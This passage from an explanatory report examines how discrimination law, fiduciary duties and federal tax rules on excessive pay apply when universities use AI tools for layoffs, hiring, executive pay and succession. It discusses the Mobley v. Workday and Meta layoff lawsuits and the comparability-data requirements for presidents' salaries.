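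Under Title VII, the employee must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated, the employee may challenge the whole process, which helps when the software combines dozens of inputs into one score. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for its business. The employee can still win by identifying an equally useful but less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. In the library, the alternative might be to divide each person's total by the months worked.

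Choosing the wrong statistic can hide the disparity. A common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, looks for a group whose success rate is below 80% of another group's. Consider a university that lays off 30 of 500 women and 12 of 500 men:

- layoff rates: 6% of women, 2.4% of men
- retention rates: 94% of women, 97.6% of men
- ratio of retention rates: 94 ÷ 97.6 = 0.96

The university easily passes the four-fifths test, although it laid off women two and a half times as often as men. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

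Age claims are harder to win. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), Jackson, Mississippi, had given junior police officers larger percentage raises than senior ones to match pay in the region. The Supreme Court accepted that older employees can bring disparate impact claims, but the older officers who sued lost because the city had relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A university might use the same defense for a merit matrix that gives smaller percentage raises to people near the top of their pay range, who tend to be older.

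Plaintiffs who win Title VII disparate impact cases can get back pay or reinstatement, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. That makes a small individual claim less attractive to a lawyer.

### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory when enforcing civil rights laws. The EEOC had already deleted its guidance on testing employment software for adverse impact. In September 2025, the agency told its staff to close their remaining disparate impact complaints.

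The order changed federal enforcement priorities but could not repeal an act of Congress. Employees can still bring disparate impact claims themselves after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving a right-to-sue notice, and some state laws allow further claims. But they can no longer expect an agency to investigate at public expense, which matters when the employer holds the data and a statistician is expensive.

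The EEOC had a limited record on AI even before the order. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never initiated a lawsuit over an employer's use of AI. It had sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over recruiting software that rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. That case involved intentional discrimination through fixed age limits, and the order does not affect intentional discrimination cases.

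### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that employers using its software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He claimed discrimination based on race, age and disability. The case is about hiring rather than pay or layoffs, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

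Mobley's first difficulty was that he had never applied to work for Workday. He argued that the company was an employment agency, which Title VII also covers. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. He then added the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, which would bring it within Title VII's definition of an employer. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him.

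In July 2024, Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers, but allowed the theory that it was the employers' agent to proceed. If Mobley's account was true, employers had delegated to Workday the traditional recruiter's job of deciding which applicants to advance and which to reject. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Lin distinguished software that takes part in decisions from a spreadsheet or an email program. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept the disparate impact claims.

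Lin also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so if vendors could never be agents, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The usual objection is that an agent acts for a particular client under that client's control, whereas a software company sells much the same product to thousands. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

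On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for the age claims. People must opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, the proposed group was people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and "were denied employment recommendations". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low and that courts examine the evidence more closely later.

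Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. Lin replied that the applicants shared an injury because each had allegedly lost the chance to compete "on equal footing" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

Determining who belonged in the group was harder, because applicants rarely know whether an employer has turned on an AI feature. The *Notice of Tentative Ruling* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that publishing Workday's customer list could harm the company, so it proposed that applicants enter employers' names on their own. More than 15,000 people joined by the March 7, 2026, deadline.

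Workday has since tried several times to narrow the case. In March 2026, Lin ruled on its motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. The lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order's practical effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June, Lin refused to remove the California claims from the case. Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights law didn't apply. Lin had earlier called that argument "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

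Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July the judge in that case refused to allow an immediate appeal of her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot, so Mobley could still lose this part of the case. Current employees who challenge a raise or a layoff have a stronger position, because *Smith v. City of Jackson* already allows them to bring such claims.

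The plaintiffs now also want nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed them on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to break up the age collective. The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the position, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says each customer chooses whether to use these features, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people.

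Workday argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance with the features on and with them off. But Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data from the case don't include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

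### What the case means for universities that use Workday

A university that uses Workday is not a defendant in *Mobley*, but a win for Workday would not protect it. If Workday is the university's agent, an employee or applicant may be able to sue both Workday and the university. If it is not, the university may be the only defendant left. Workday's defense also strengthens a claim against its customers, because the company says that employers switch on the features and make the decisions.

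The agent theory would also fit some pay and succession tools better than others. A program that calculates severance from years of service using the university's own formula applies the employer's rule, much as a spreadsheet does. A tool that recommends successors using a vendor's model helps make the choice. A score that only shows managers which employees might resign falls somewhere between the two, and *Mobley* has not settled how much influence a tool must have for the theory to apply.

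Universities should know which software features they have enabled, when, and for which decisions. They also have an advantage over the *Mobley* plaintiffs' expert, because personnel records normally include employees' ages and sexes. A university could use this data to test a layoff ranking for bias before anyone loses a job, but if it ignored the results, they might later become evidence against it.

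### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

The layoffs challenged in a July 2026 lawsuit against Meta are closer to a university reduction in force. Meta had announced in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. Twenty-six current and former employees sued anonymously in federal court in California on July 13, alleging that Meta had used AI-assisted tools to choose whom to lay off and had disadvantaged people on medical, parental or disability leave.

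*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the tools named in the complaint, including Metamate, an internal language model assistant; "second brain" agents trained on employees' messages and documents; dashboards showing how much each person used AI; software that helped write performance reviews; and productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browsing. The plaintiffs allege that Meta did not pause or adjust the scoring during leave, so a person's scores fell while they were legitimately away. The allegation is unproven, but it describes the cataloguer's problem on a much larger scale.

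*Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* (Tilo, 2026) describes a scientist who learned of her layoff two days before she gave birth. Another plaintiff said that his performance review linked a demotion to his return from medical leave. The complaint, which has 21 counts under federal and state law, alleges that Meta did not rely on the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work" (quoted in *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans*, Ars Technica, 2026).

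Meta replied that people had made all the decisions. Linh Doan, a human resources director, said in a court declaration that business leaders had used neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She also said that no plaintiff lost a job because of leave or disability, and that AI made none of the selections.

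Even if that is true, software may have influenced the result. Performance ratings were among Meta's criteria, and the plaintiffs say AI-assisted reviews affected those ratings. A manager who chose between two employees by comparing their ratings could pass on a penalty for taking leave without ever seeing an AI score. To rule this out, someone would have to examine how Meta produced the ratings, as well as who signed the final list.

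The plaintiffs had agreed to settle employment disputes individually through arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. They therefore asked the court only to delay their dismissals until an independent audit of the selection process, and to leave their individual claims to arbitrators. Job applicants have no arbitration agreement with Workday, which is one reason *Mobley* can proceed in open court.

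On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs. He found "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than a likelihood of winning, but ruled that most of the harm was reversible because an arbitrator could later award money for lost wages, health insurance or stock. According to Sellers, the judge's order cited an earlier ruling involving the University of Arizona on this point, and an employee trying to stop a university layoff would probably face the same obstacle.

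Orrick treated immigration differently. Four plaintiffs had visas that Meta sponsored, and if they lost their jobs, they would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes his view that this would "likely constitute irreparable harm". *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that he ordered Meta to explain by July 23 "how and why" it had selected those four. Universities sponsor many foreign researchers, so the distinction could matter in a university layoff.

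The plaintiffs' main problem was a lack of evidence. According to Wiessner in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, Orrick observed that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", and he had to accept Meta's account because the plaintiffs had nothing to rebut it. Their lawyers publicly asked Meta employees to come forward with information.

At a hearing on August 24, Orrick indicated that he would probably refuse a longer injunction too. He was not persuaded that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and suggested that they pursue the audit in arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). Arbitration is usually confidential, so the public might never learn whether the layoffs depended on AI, even if the audit is completed.

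### Contracts that move the cost

A contract can determine whether the vendor or the university pays for a harmful recommendation, but it can't take away the employee's claim against the university. Contracts assign these losses mainly through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other. Vendors often limit this indemnity to matters such as copyright claims, disclaim any promise that the product is suitable for a particular decision, and require the customer to comply with employment law.

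A contract's liability cap can matter more than its indemnity. If a university pays $150,000 a year for a product and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, a lawsuit costing $900,000 would leave the university with $750,000 to pay, even if the vendor caused the whole problem.

Without a suitable contract, the university may recover nothing from its software vendor. The Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer liable under Title VII had no federal right to collect part of the cost from a union that shared the blame. A broad indemnity may also be unenforceable. In a 2010 case about inaccessible apartments, a federal appeals court refused to let a developer shift all of its liability under disability and housing laws onto its architect, because that would have weakened the developer's incentive to obey those laws.

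Access to records deserves as much attention as money. To defend a ranking, a university will need the settings, model version and inputs used to produce it. If the vendor can treat these as trade secrets or delete them when the contract ends, the university may be unable to justify its decision. Public universities are also constrained because many states restrict their agencies' promises to indemnify private companies.

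### Immunity at public universities

Private universities have no special protection from employment suits. Most public universities count as arms of their state, and the Constitution generally protects states from private lawsuits for damages in federal court unless the state consents or Congress has validly removed the protection. The result depends on which law the employee uses:

| Claim against a state university | Can an employee seek damages in federal court? |
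|---|---|
| Race or sex discrimination under Title VII | Yes |
| Age discrimination under federal law | Generally no |
| Disability discrimination in employment under the Americans with Disabilities Act | Generally no |
| Leave to care for a family member | Yes |
| Leave for the employee's own illness | Generally no |

In *Kimel v. Florida Board of Regents* (2000), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity from age discrimination claims. In one of the disputes, faculty and librarians at two Florida universities claimed that withholding promised market adjustments to pay had a disparate impact on older staff. In a related case, two professors at the University of Montevallo in Alabama challenged an evaluation system on the same grounds. Because of its ruling on immunity, the court never decided whether the pay or the evaluations were unfair.

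A state university's immunity from suit has exceptions. An employee can often sue the responsible official for an order to stop a continuing violation, including an order of reinstatement, but can't get back pay from the state this way. Federal disability law also allows suits against universities that accept federal funds, and some states permit claims under their own laws. The EEOC can sue a state university over age discrimination, but such suits have become less useful because the agency has retreated from disparate-impact claims.

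If courts continue to accept the agent theory in *Mobley*, it could matter most at public universities. A private vendor doesn't normally share a state's immunity, so an older professor who could not get damages from the university might be able to seek them from the company whose tool ranked her. No court is known to have ruled on such a claim.

### Three accounts of misplaced blame

Legal liability can settle who pays without settling who was at fault. So many people contribute to an official decision that it can be hard to say who is responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that each official should answer for their own contribution, rather than placing the blame only on the person at the top or on the organization as a whole. In his view, ignorance or compulsion can excuse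 an official, but not ignorance of something the official ought to have known.

Thompson's approach works well in the library case, where the installer could have checked one setting and the analyst could have asked one question. But dividing blame this way may mean that no one is more than slightly to blame for a serious harm. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit, in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), argue that an organization can itself bear responsibility beyond its members' individual shares. Employment law does something similar when it makes the university pay for the whole loss.

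The philosopher of technology Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes no one may be responsible for the harm a machine causes. He held that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can predict and control, and that neither the maker nor the operator can fully do so once a machine keeps learning from experience. This might apply to a departure-risk model that retrains itself, but not to a merit matrix or to the library ranking, whose error anyone could have found by dividing two numbers.

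Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), replies that we can hold people responsible even when technology is unpredictable. A university chooses whether to use such a system, and can test it or switch it off. Matthias's supporters could answer that this makes the university responsible for taking a risk, not for the particular injustice that followed. The distinction matters more for moral blame than for disparate impact law, which doesn't require the employer to have foreseen the harm.

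Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was concerned that blame lands on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 to show how criticism can focus on operators who had limited control.

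The human resources analyst is the person in the library most likely to become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. Discrimination law directs most claims at the employer, so the analyst mainly risks internal discipline and public criticism. Elish's account can also be used to excuse people who had real control, such as a vice president who had a week to review one name, could see the leave record and had the power to reject the ranking.

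In both lawsuits, the company attributes the decisions to humans. Workday says recruiters at other organizations made the rejections, though if the plaintiffs are right, those recruiters were working from rankings supplied by Workday's software. Meta says its own business leaders decided on the layoffs, and it is legally responsible for their choices whether or not AI helped them.

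## What must a governing board do before it relies on software for an executive's pay, exit or successor?

A board that sets its president's pay is more often accused of paying too much or buying a quiet departure than of discrimination, which is the main issue in the Workday and Meta lawsuits but seldom comes up in these decisions. Trustees answer for such decisions under their fiduciary duties to the university and, at most private institutions, under federal tax rules on excessive pay. Neither set of rules mentions AI, but both let a board use software to gather and organize evidence, as long as the trustees can judge that evidence and make the decision themselves.

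### Care and loyalty

Trustees are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act for the university's benefit. Their duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay reasonable attention before they decide, and their duty of loyalty requires them to put the university's interests ahead of their own or a friend's. In 1997, New York's Board of Regents, which oversees education in the state, removed 18 of the 19 trustees of Adelphi, a private university. Its reasons included two trustees' business dealings with the university and the way the trustees had set the president's pay.

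Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. Courts don't usually ask whether the board made the best decision. The rule comes from company law, and many states apply it or something similar to nonprofit boards. Trustees of public universities must also follow the statutes that created their boards.

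*AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) points out that the business judgment rule leaves room for intuition but requires directors to own their decisions. They can delegate the preparation, but they must organize and supervise the people who do it. A trustee who reads a pay survey and then votes partly on instinct may therefore have a stronger defense than one who accepts a program's figure without thinking about it.

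### Does a chatbot count as an expert?

No trustee can check every figure in a board packet, so the law lets directors rely on others. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, the most influential in the United States, protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when directors rely on outside experts, if the company selected them with reasonable care.

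California's company law has a similar list, which is discussed in a post about AI on the legal news site JD Supra. It covers officers and employees whom the director considers reliable and competent; lawyers, accountants and "other persons" on matters within their expertise; and committees on which the director doesn't sit. The state's law on nonprofit directors is much the same.

A chatbot is a poor fit for these lists because it isn't an officer, an employee or a committee, and the law does not treat software as a person. Trustees have a better argument that they are relying on the person who presents the software's work. If the vice president for human resources checks the salaries in an AI-drafted memo and vouches for them, the trustees are relying on her report, much as they would if she had used a spreadsheet. But if she forwards the memo unread, she has not applied her expertise,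 and trustees who know this would struggle to show good faith.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, who had not studied the terms himself. The Delaware Supreme Court held that his presentation was not a report they could rely on, because the statute protects good-faith reliance but not blind reliance. Trustees could be in the same position if they rely on a fluent summary from a language model and nobody in the room knows where its figures came from.

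Recent commentary applies that principle to AI. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), published by Columbia Law School, argues that a board must continue to review its reliance on an AI system after adopting it. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), this typically requires a manager responsible for the system, regular reports to the board, periodic performance reviews and a way to raise problems. Both posts mainly concern companies that use AI continuously to monitor risks. A compensation committee that meets a few times a year could reasonably do less, such as having someone recheck the tool's sources before each use.

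Montagnani and Passador (2026) go further, arguing that courts should defer to directors only where algorithms "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment". Otherwise, they warn, the business judgment rule may protect directors who leave the decision to software. The two cases are hard to tell apart, because a committee may adopt a recommended salary unchanged whether or not it thought hard about it. The questions that trustees asked, the alternatives they considered and any figures they corrected would be better evidence of judgment than the final salary.

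Boards have reason to hold software to a stricter standard than consultants. Trustees can question a consultant about a choice of peers, and the consultant has a professional reputation to lose. A model can also explain its figure, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that figure. The stricter standard may still be unfair, since boards have long accepted consultants' figures with few questions. It could also encourage boards to hire consultants who use the same software and don't mention it.

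All of this is still prediction. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risks, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A university case may be even less likely, because private nonprofit universities have no shareholders, and in most states professors and students can't sue over a breach of the trustees' duties. The state attorney general or another trustee usually has to bring the case.

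### The tax on excessive pay

Federal tax law is more specific. Section 4958 of the tax code applies when a charity gives an insider more than the value of what it gets in return, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls an excess benefit transaction. Insiders, or "disqualified persons", include the president, the chief financial officer, voting trustees and anyone else who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years.

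Reasonable pay is what similar organizations would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. The IRS's *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, part of its manual for examiners, counts bonuses, deferred pay and severance as well as salary. A board therefore can't make an excessive package reasonable by moving some of it into the exit terms.

Suppose that reasonable pay for a president is $700,000 and the board pays $900,000. The excess is $200,000, with these consequences:

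- The president owes a 25% tax, or $50,000, and must repay the $200,000 with interest.
- A president who doesn't repay in time owes a further 200%, or $400,000.
- Trustees and officers who knowingly approved the payment owe 10%, or $20,000, between them.

The last figure is also the most that managers can owe for any one transaction, however large. The president therefore has much more to lose than the trustees if the board relies on bad data. In serious cases, the IRS can also revoke the university's tax exemption.

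Fixed payments in a first contract are exempt if the person was not already an insider. This often helps a president hired from another university, at least until the parties extend or materially change the contract. A payment set by a formula also counts as fixed if nobody has discretion over the result. Software could calculate such a payment from a salary and a number of months, but a bonus that trustees choose later with a model's help would not qualify.

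Most public universities fall outside section 4958. The IRS excludes governmental units and their affiliates if they are exempt from tax on other grounds or do not have to file the annual return that charities file. But a public university's fundraising foundation is often a separate charity, so the rules may cover a salary supplement it pays the president, depending on the foundation's status and the president's influence over it.

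Some public boards use the same standard anyway. When Florida Atlantic University raised its president's salary to $505,000 in 2019, its board paper cited a consultant's finding that the package was within the range at comparable universities and reasonable under IRS regulations.

### Three conditions for a pay memo

According to the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption*, an executive's pay is presumed reasonable if the board meets three conditions. People without a conflict of interest must approve the pay in advance, after obtaining and relying on appropriate comparability data (evidence of what similar institutions pay for similar posts), and must document their reasons at the time. The IRS can then overcome the presumption only with evidence that undermines the data. A board that misses a condition hasn't necessarily broken the law, but the IRS will consider all the facts instead of presuming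 the pay is reasonable.

At a private university, the vice president for human resources might ask a language model to choose peer institutions, find their presidents' pay and draft a memo recommending a salary. The compensation committee would receive the memo a week before it votes.

First, the president, the president's family and anyone who works under the president's direction can't take part in the committee's decision. This would normally exclude a trustee who is also a professor at the university. The president may answer the committee's questions but must leave before the debate. Software can't replace the committee, because the regulation requires a body made up of individuals.

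However, the rule doesn't cover the person who prepares the data. The vice president reports to the president and may hope the president will give her a raise. She could choose peers that favor the president, ask the model several times and keep the highest answer, or mention in the prompt that the president is outstanding. The committee can avoid this by having its own consultant or the board's secretary select the peers and run the tool.

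An AI-drafted memo is most likely to fail the second condition. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) illustrates this condition with a university whose trustees rely on a national survey in which presidents earn between 100 and 700 units of pay. The survey doesn't sort the presidents by the size, revenue, ranking or location of their universities, and no committee member is an expert on pay in higher education. The data are not good enough, even though a salary of 600 is within the range.

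In a second example, the survey sorts universities by size and region, and presidents at comparable institutions earn between 200 and 300. The committee considers the president's long service and chooses 275, and this time the data are appropriate. A chatbot asked what university presidents earn would tend to produce evidence like that in the first example. For it to produce figures for comparable institutions, someone has to tell it which characteristics matter and connect it to real pay data.

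A board doesn't have to buy a pay survey. In 2001, the IRS and the Treasury Department said that an organization could compile its own comparability data, so using software to collect salaries from contracts and tax filings should be acceptable in principle. Someone still needs to check each figure against its source, because language models can produce plausible but false numbers or attribute a real salary to the wrong person.

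Even accurate figures may not be comparable. Florida A&M University's *Florida SUS Comparatives* (2026), a table of presidents' pay in the State University System, lists a base salary of $1.2 million and a potential bonus of $696,000 for the University of Central Florida's president. The University of West Florida's *Presidential Salary Survey* lists a total of $1,701,982 for the same post. A memo that compared one president's total with another's base salary would mislead the committee.

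A board also needs to know which figures are missing. A compensation study for Florida Polytechnic University (2024) noted that two peers, Michigan Technological University and the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology, had not responded to its records request. A model might fill such a gap with an estimate, or leave out the two universities without any note in its output.

The third condition is a written record. It must include the terms and date of approval, who was present and who voted, the comparability data and how the committee got them, and what any member with a conflict did. If the pay is outside the range of the data, the committee must explain why. The committee must complete the record by its next meeting or within 60 days after its final action, whichever is later.

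A note that "AI analysis supports this salary" would not explain how the committee got its data. The regulation predates language models and doesn't say what else to keep. A sensible record would contain the product's name and version, the instructions, every output the committee received, the original sources and the name of whoever checked them. Also keeping the rejected outputs would show whether someone kept asking until the model gave a convenient answer.

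### A separate protection for professional advice

Trustees have another defense against the 10% tax if they gave a suitable professional all the facts and relied on that person's reasoned written opinion, because they ordinarily haven't then acted "knowingly". Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4958-1 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, a copy of the regulation, limits these professionals to lawyers, accountants with relevant expertise and independent valuation experts. The last group includes compensation consultants, who must regularly do this kind of work, be qualified for it and certify in the opinion that they meet both requirements.

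An AI model fits none of these categories, however good its analysis. A consultant could use one to draft an opinion and then sign it, but the opinion must apply the legal standards to the facts. An opinion that only recites the facts and states a conclusion doesn't count, and this weakness is common in both hurried human reports and generated ones. A reasoned opinion can protect trustees even if its conclusion later proves wrong.

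This defense protects only the managers. If the consultant was wrong and the pay was excessive, the president still owes the 25% tax. A committee that meets the three conditions protects both, because its members ordinarily have not acted knowingly and the president's pay is presumed reasonable.

### How the choice of peers decides the salary

Many boards aim for the median, the middle figure when they list the peers' salaries in order. Suppose that the university's five peers pay their presidents between $520,000 and $900,000. Somebody then replaces the two lowest-paying peers with universities that pay $780,000 and $950,000:

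| Peer group | Presidents' salaries | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $520,000, $560,000, $610,000, $700,000, $900,000 | $610,000 |
| Revised | $610,000, $700,000, $780,000, $900,000, $950,000 | $780,000 |

Three of the five peers are the same, yet the median rises by $170,000, or 28%. Over a five-year contract, the difference is $850,000 before any raises. The software can calculate both medians correctly, and the memo can truthfully describe either one as the middle of the market.

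The tax rules might not catch this. A salary of $780,000 is within the range of both groups, so the committee would not have to explain a departure from the data. The IRS would have to show that the two new peers were not comparable.

In real salary data, the median also depends on which universities are compared. Base salaries in Florida A&M's table run from $490,000 to $2 million, and the median for the 11 presidents listed is $875,000. For five of the smaller universities (Florida A&M, Florida Gulf Coast, Florida Polytechnic, New College and West Florida), the median is $650,000.

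A university can have good reasons to use wealthier peers. If it wants to expand its research, for example, it may need to recruit from larger institutions. West Florida's survey openly separated Florida's public universities, current peers and "aspirant" institutions, the ones it hoped to resemble. A committee that uses a language model could choose its peers by written criteria before anyone looks up a salary, then check how much the median changes when it removes each peer in turn.

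### Three decisions and the records behind them

Recent decisions by three public boards show how much difference the record makes. None of them is known to have involved AI.

On December 12, 2025, the Florida Board of Governors raised the base salary of Ray Rodrigues, chancellor of the state's university system, to $600,000 under a new contract. Orlando Weekly reported his previous salary as more than $441,000. Private money from the board's foundation pays for the increase. With a maximum bonus of 20% and allowances for housing and a car, his annual package could reach $807,000.

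The Florida Board of Governors (2025) listed a summary of its compensation study on the public agenda, alongside the draft contract. In the debate transcribed in its *December 12 2025 Meeting Minutes* (2026), board member Eric Silagy objected that the study included some university systems but left out other large ones with "no explanation". He also wanted to know how experienced the other chancellors were and whether they had doctorates or had led a university.

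Alan Levine, the vice chair, called these points valid but argued that the raise was a good "interim step" until a fuller study. He said the raise would move Rodrigues from about the 10th percentile of his peers to the 25th. Silagy cast the only recorded vote against the contract. At a private university, such opposition could also protect a trustee from the tax on managers, because the IRS doesn't count someone who properly opposed a payment as having taken part in it.

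The Florida Board of Governors' *Amended and Restated Employment Agreement* (2025) ties the chancellor's salary to a study of peers' pay due by November 1, 2026. If his 2026 evaluation meets or exceeds expectations, his salary from January 2027 will be set at the study's 50th percentile. The board can raise his salary but not reduce it. It agreed to these terms before anyone had chosen the peers, and whoever chooses them can largely determine the raise. Using software for the study would make it even more important to document that choice.

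The University of Memphis has a narrower rule for presidents who return to teaching. Its *University President Retreat Salary Policy* (2025) requires a former president's faculty salary to be at least the average for full-time professors of the same rank and discipline in the department, and at most 125% of the highest salary in that group. If the average is $120,000 and the highest is $160,000, the board can choose any salary from $120,000 to $200,000.

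A program could calculate those limits, but choosing a salary between them takes judgment, because the board must consider six factors, including the president's previous faculty salary, the quality of their administrative work and their expected contribution to the department. The limits also depend heavily on the best-paid professor's salary. If it were $220,000 instead of $160,000, the maximum would rise to $275,000. The board can also make an exception for "extraordinary administrative service", which the policy doesn't define. Still, anyone can compare the salary the board chooses with a rule it adopted in advance.

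The University of Louisville left much less for outsiders to examine. On March 24, 2025, the board's two leaders told President Kim Schatzel, in an email obtained by Louisville Public Media, that they had enough evidence to fire her for cause, but that the board would dismiss her without cause two days later unless she resigned (*Resign or be terminated*, 2025). She resigned on March 26 with a $700,000 package.

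WDRB (2025), a local television station, reported that she would get $400,000 plus an unspecified amount of deferred pay within about a month, and another $300,000 in monthly installments. A job review less than a year earlier had praised her "strong performance". The agreement barred both sides from disparaging each other, and the board has not made its reasons public. Its former chair, Diane Medley, said only that dismissal without cause would have been less disruptive for everyone.

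That may have been a sensible reason to settle. Suppose a university would owe nothing if it proved cause but $2 million if a court disagreed. Ignoring legal fees and disruption, a $700,000 settlement is cheaper on average only if the university's chance of losing is above 35% ($700,000 ÷ $2 million). A language model will readily estimate that chance, but a change in its estimate from 30% to 40% would reverse the advice. A board that used such an estimate would need to know what evidence supported it and have a lawyer check it.

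Without the Louisville board's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the board saved the university money or overpaid to avoid embarrassment. Florida's contract limits that uncertainty by fixing the exit terms in advance. The board can dismiss the chancellor without cause only by a two-thirds vote at a public meeting, and he gets no more than 20 weeks' salary, about $231,000 at his current rate. The payments stop if he finds another job.

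### Succession plans

Trustees have no benchmark like the median salary against which to check a succession plan. A leaked plan can also do harm by revealing, for example, who is thinking of retiring or which vice president the board considers unready. People who learn they rank low may leave, and the favorite may start to act like the next president. Trustees therefore have good reason to limit who can see a plan and to keep it out of any AI product that may store it or use it for training.

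Public boards have less freedom to keep the discussion private because open-meeting laws generally require them to deliberate and vote in public, with exceptions that vary by state. Kentucky allows a closed session about appointing or dismissing an individual, and Louisville's trustees met privately before announcing Schatzel's departure. At the same meeting, they hired the provost, Gerry Bradley, as president without a national search. Text messages later showed that several trustees had arranged to speak with him five days earlier.

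Florida's law is stricter. Presidential searches there begin with a briefing on it, as the University of West Florida (2026) search timeline shows. In a 1979 case, *Blackford v. School Board of Orange County*, a Florida appeals court held that a school superintendent had helped a board evade the law by meeting its members privately, one after another. A shared AI assistant that passed one trustee's private comments about a candidate to another might create the same problem, though no court is known to have considered the question.

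Conflicts of interest are also harder to avoid in succession planning than in setting pay. The incumbent president usually knows the candidates best and may supply most of the ratings. But a president who wants to stay may rate every candidate as unready, and one who is leaving may favor a loyal deputy. Putting those ratings into a readiness grid adds no independent evidence.

The board can ask for ratings from people who don't depend on the president, interview the candidates itself, and have trustees write down their own rankings before they see the software's. It should also keep the president's ratings separate from everyone else's in the system, so that trustees can see whether the software's ranking changes when the president's ratings are left out.

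Choosing an insider also affects how the board sets pay. A chief financial officer who becomes president of a private university was already an insider under section 4958, so the exemption for a first contract doesn't apply. The same may be true of a provost with enough influence over the budget. The board would need proper comparability data for either of them, but might not need it for an outsider on the same fixed salary.

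### Trustees who use chatbots

Individual trustees may consult AI even if the board hasn't adopted it. The Association of Governing Boards of Universities and Colleges (AGB) offers its members a chatbot, the AGB Board Bot, which draws on the association's reports, books and statements. It could help a trustee learn what a compensation committee normally does. But general advice on governance is not evidence of what a particular president should earn, and the association doesn't present the bot as a source of salary data.

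Trustees may be less prepared for such tools than the staff who support them. AGB's *From Curiosity to Confidence* describes a survey of more than 120 governance professionals, which found that staff were fluent with digital tools but trustees were less comfortable with new technology. Most respondents worked for boards, so the finding largely reflects the staff's view of trustees.

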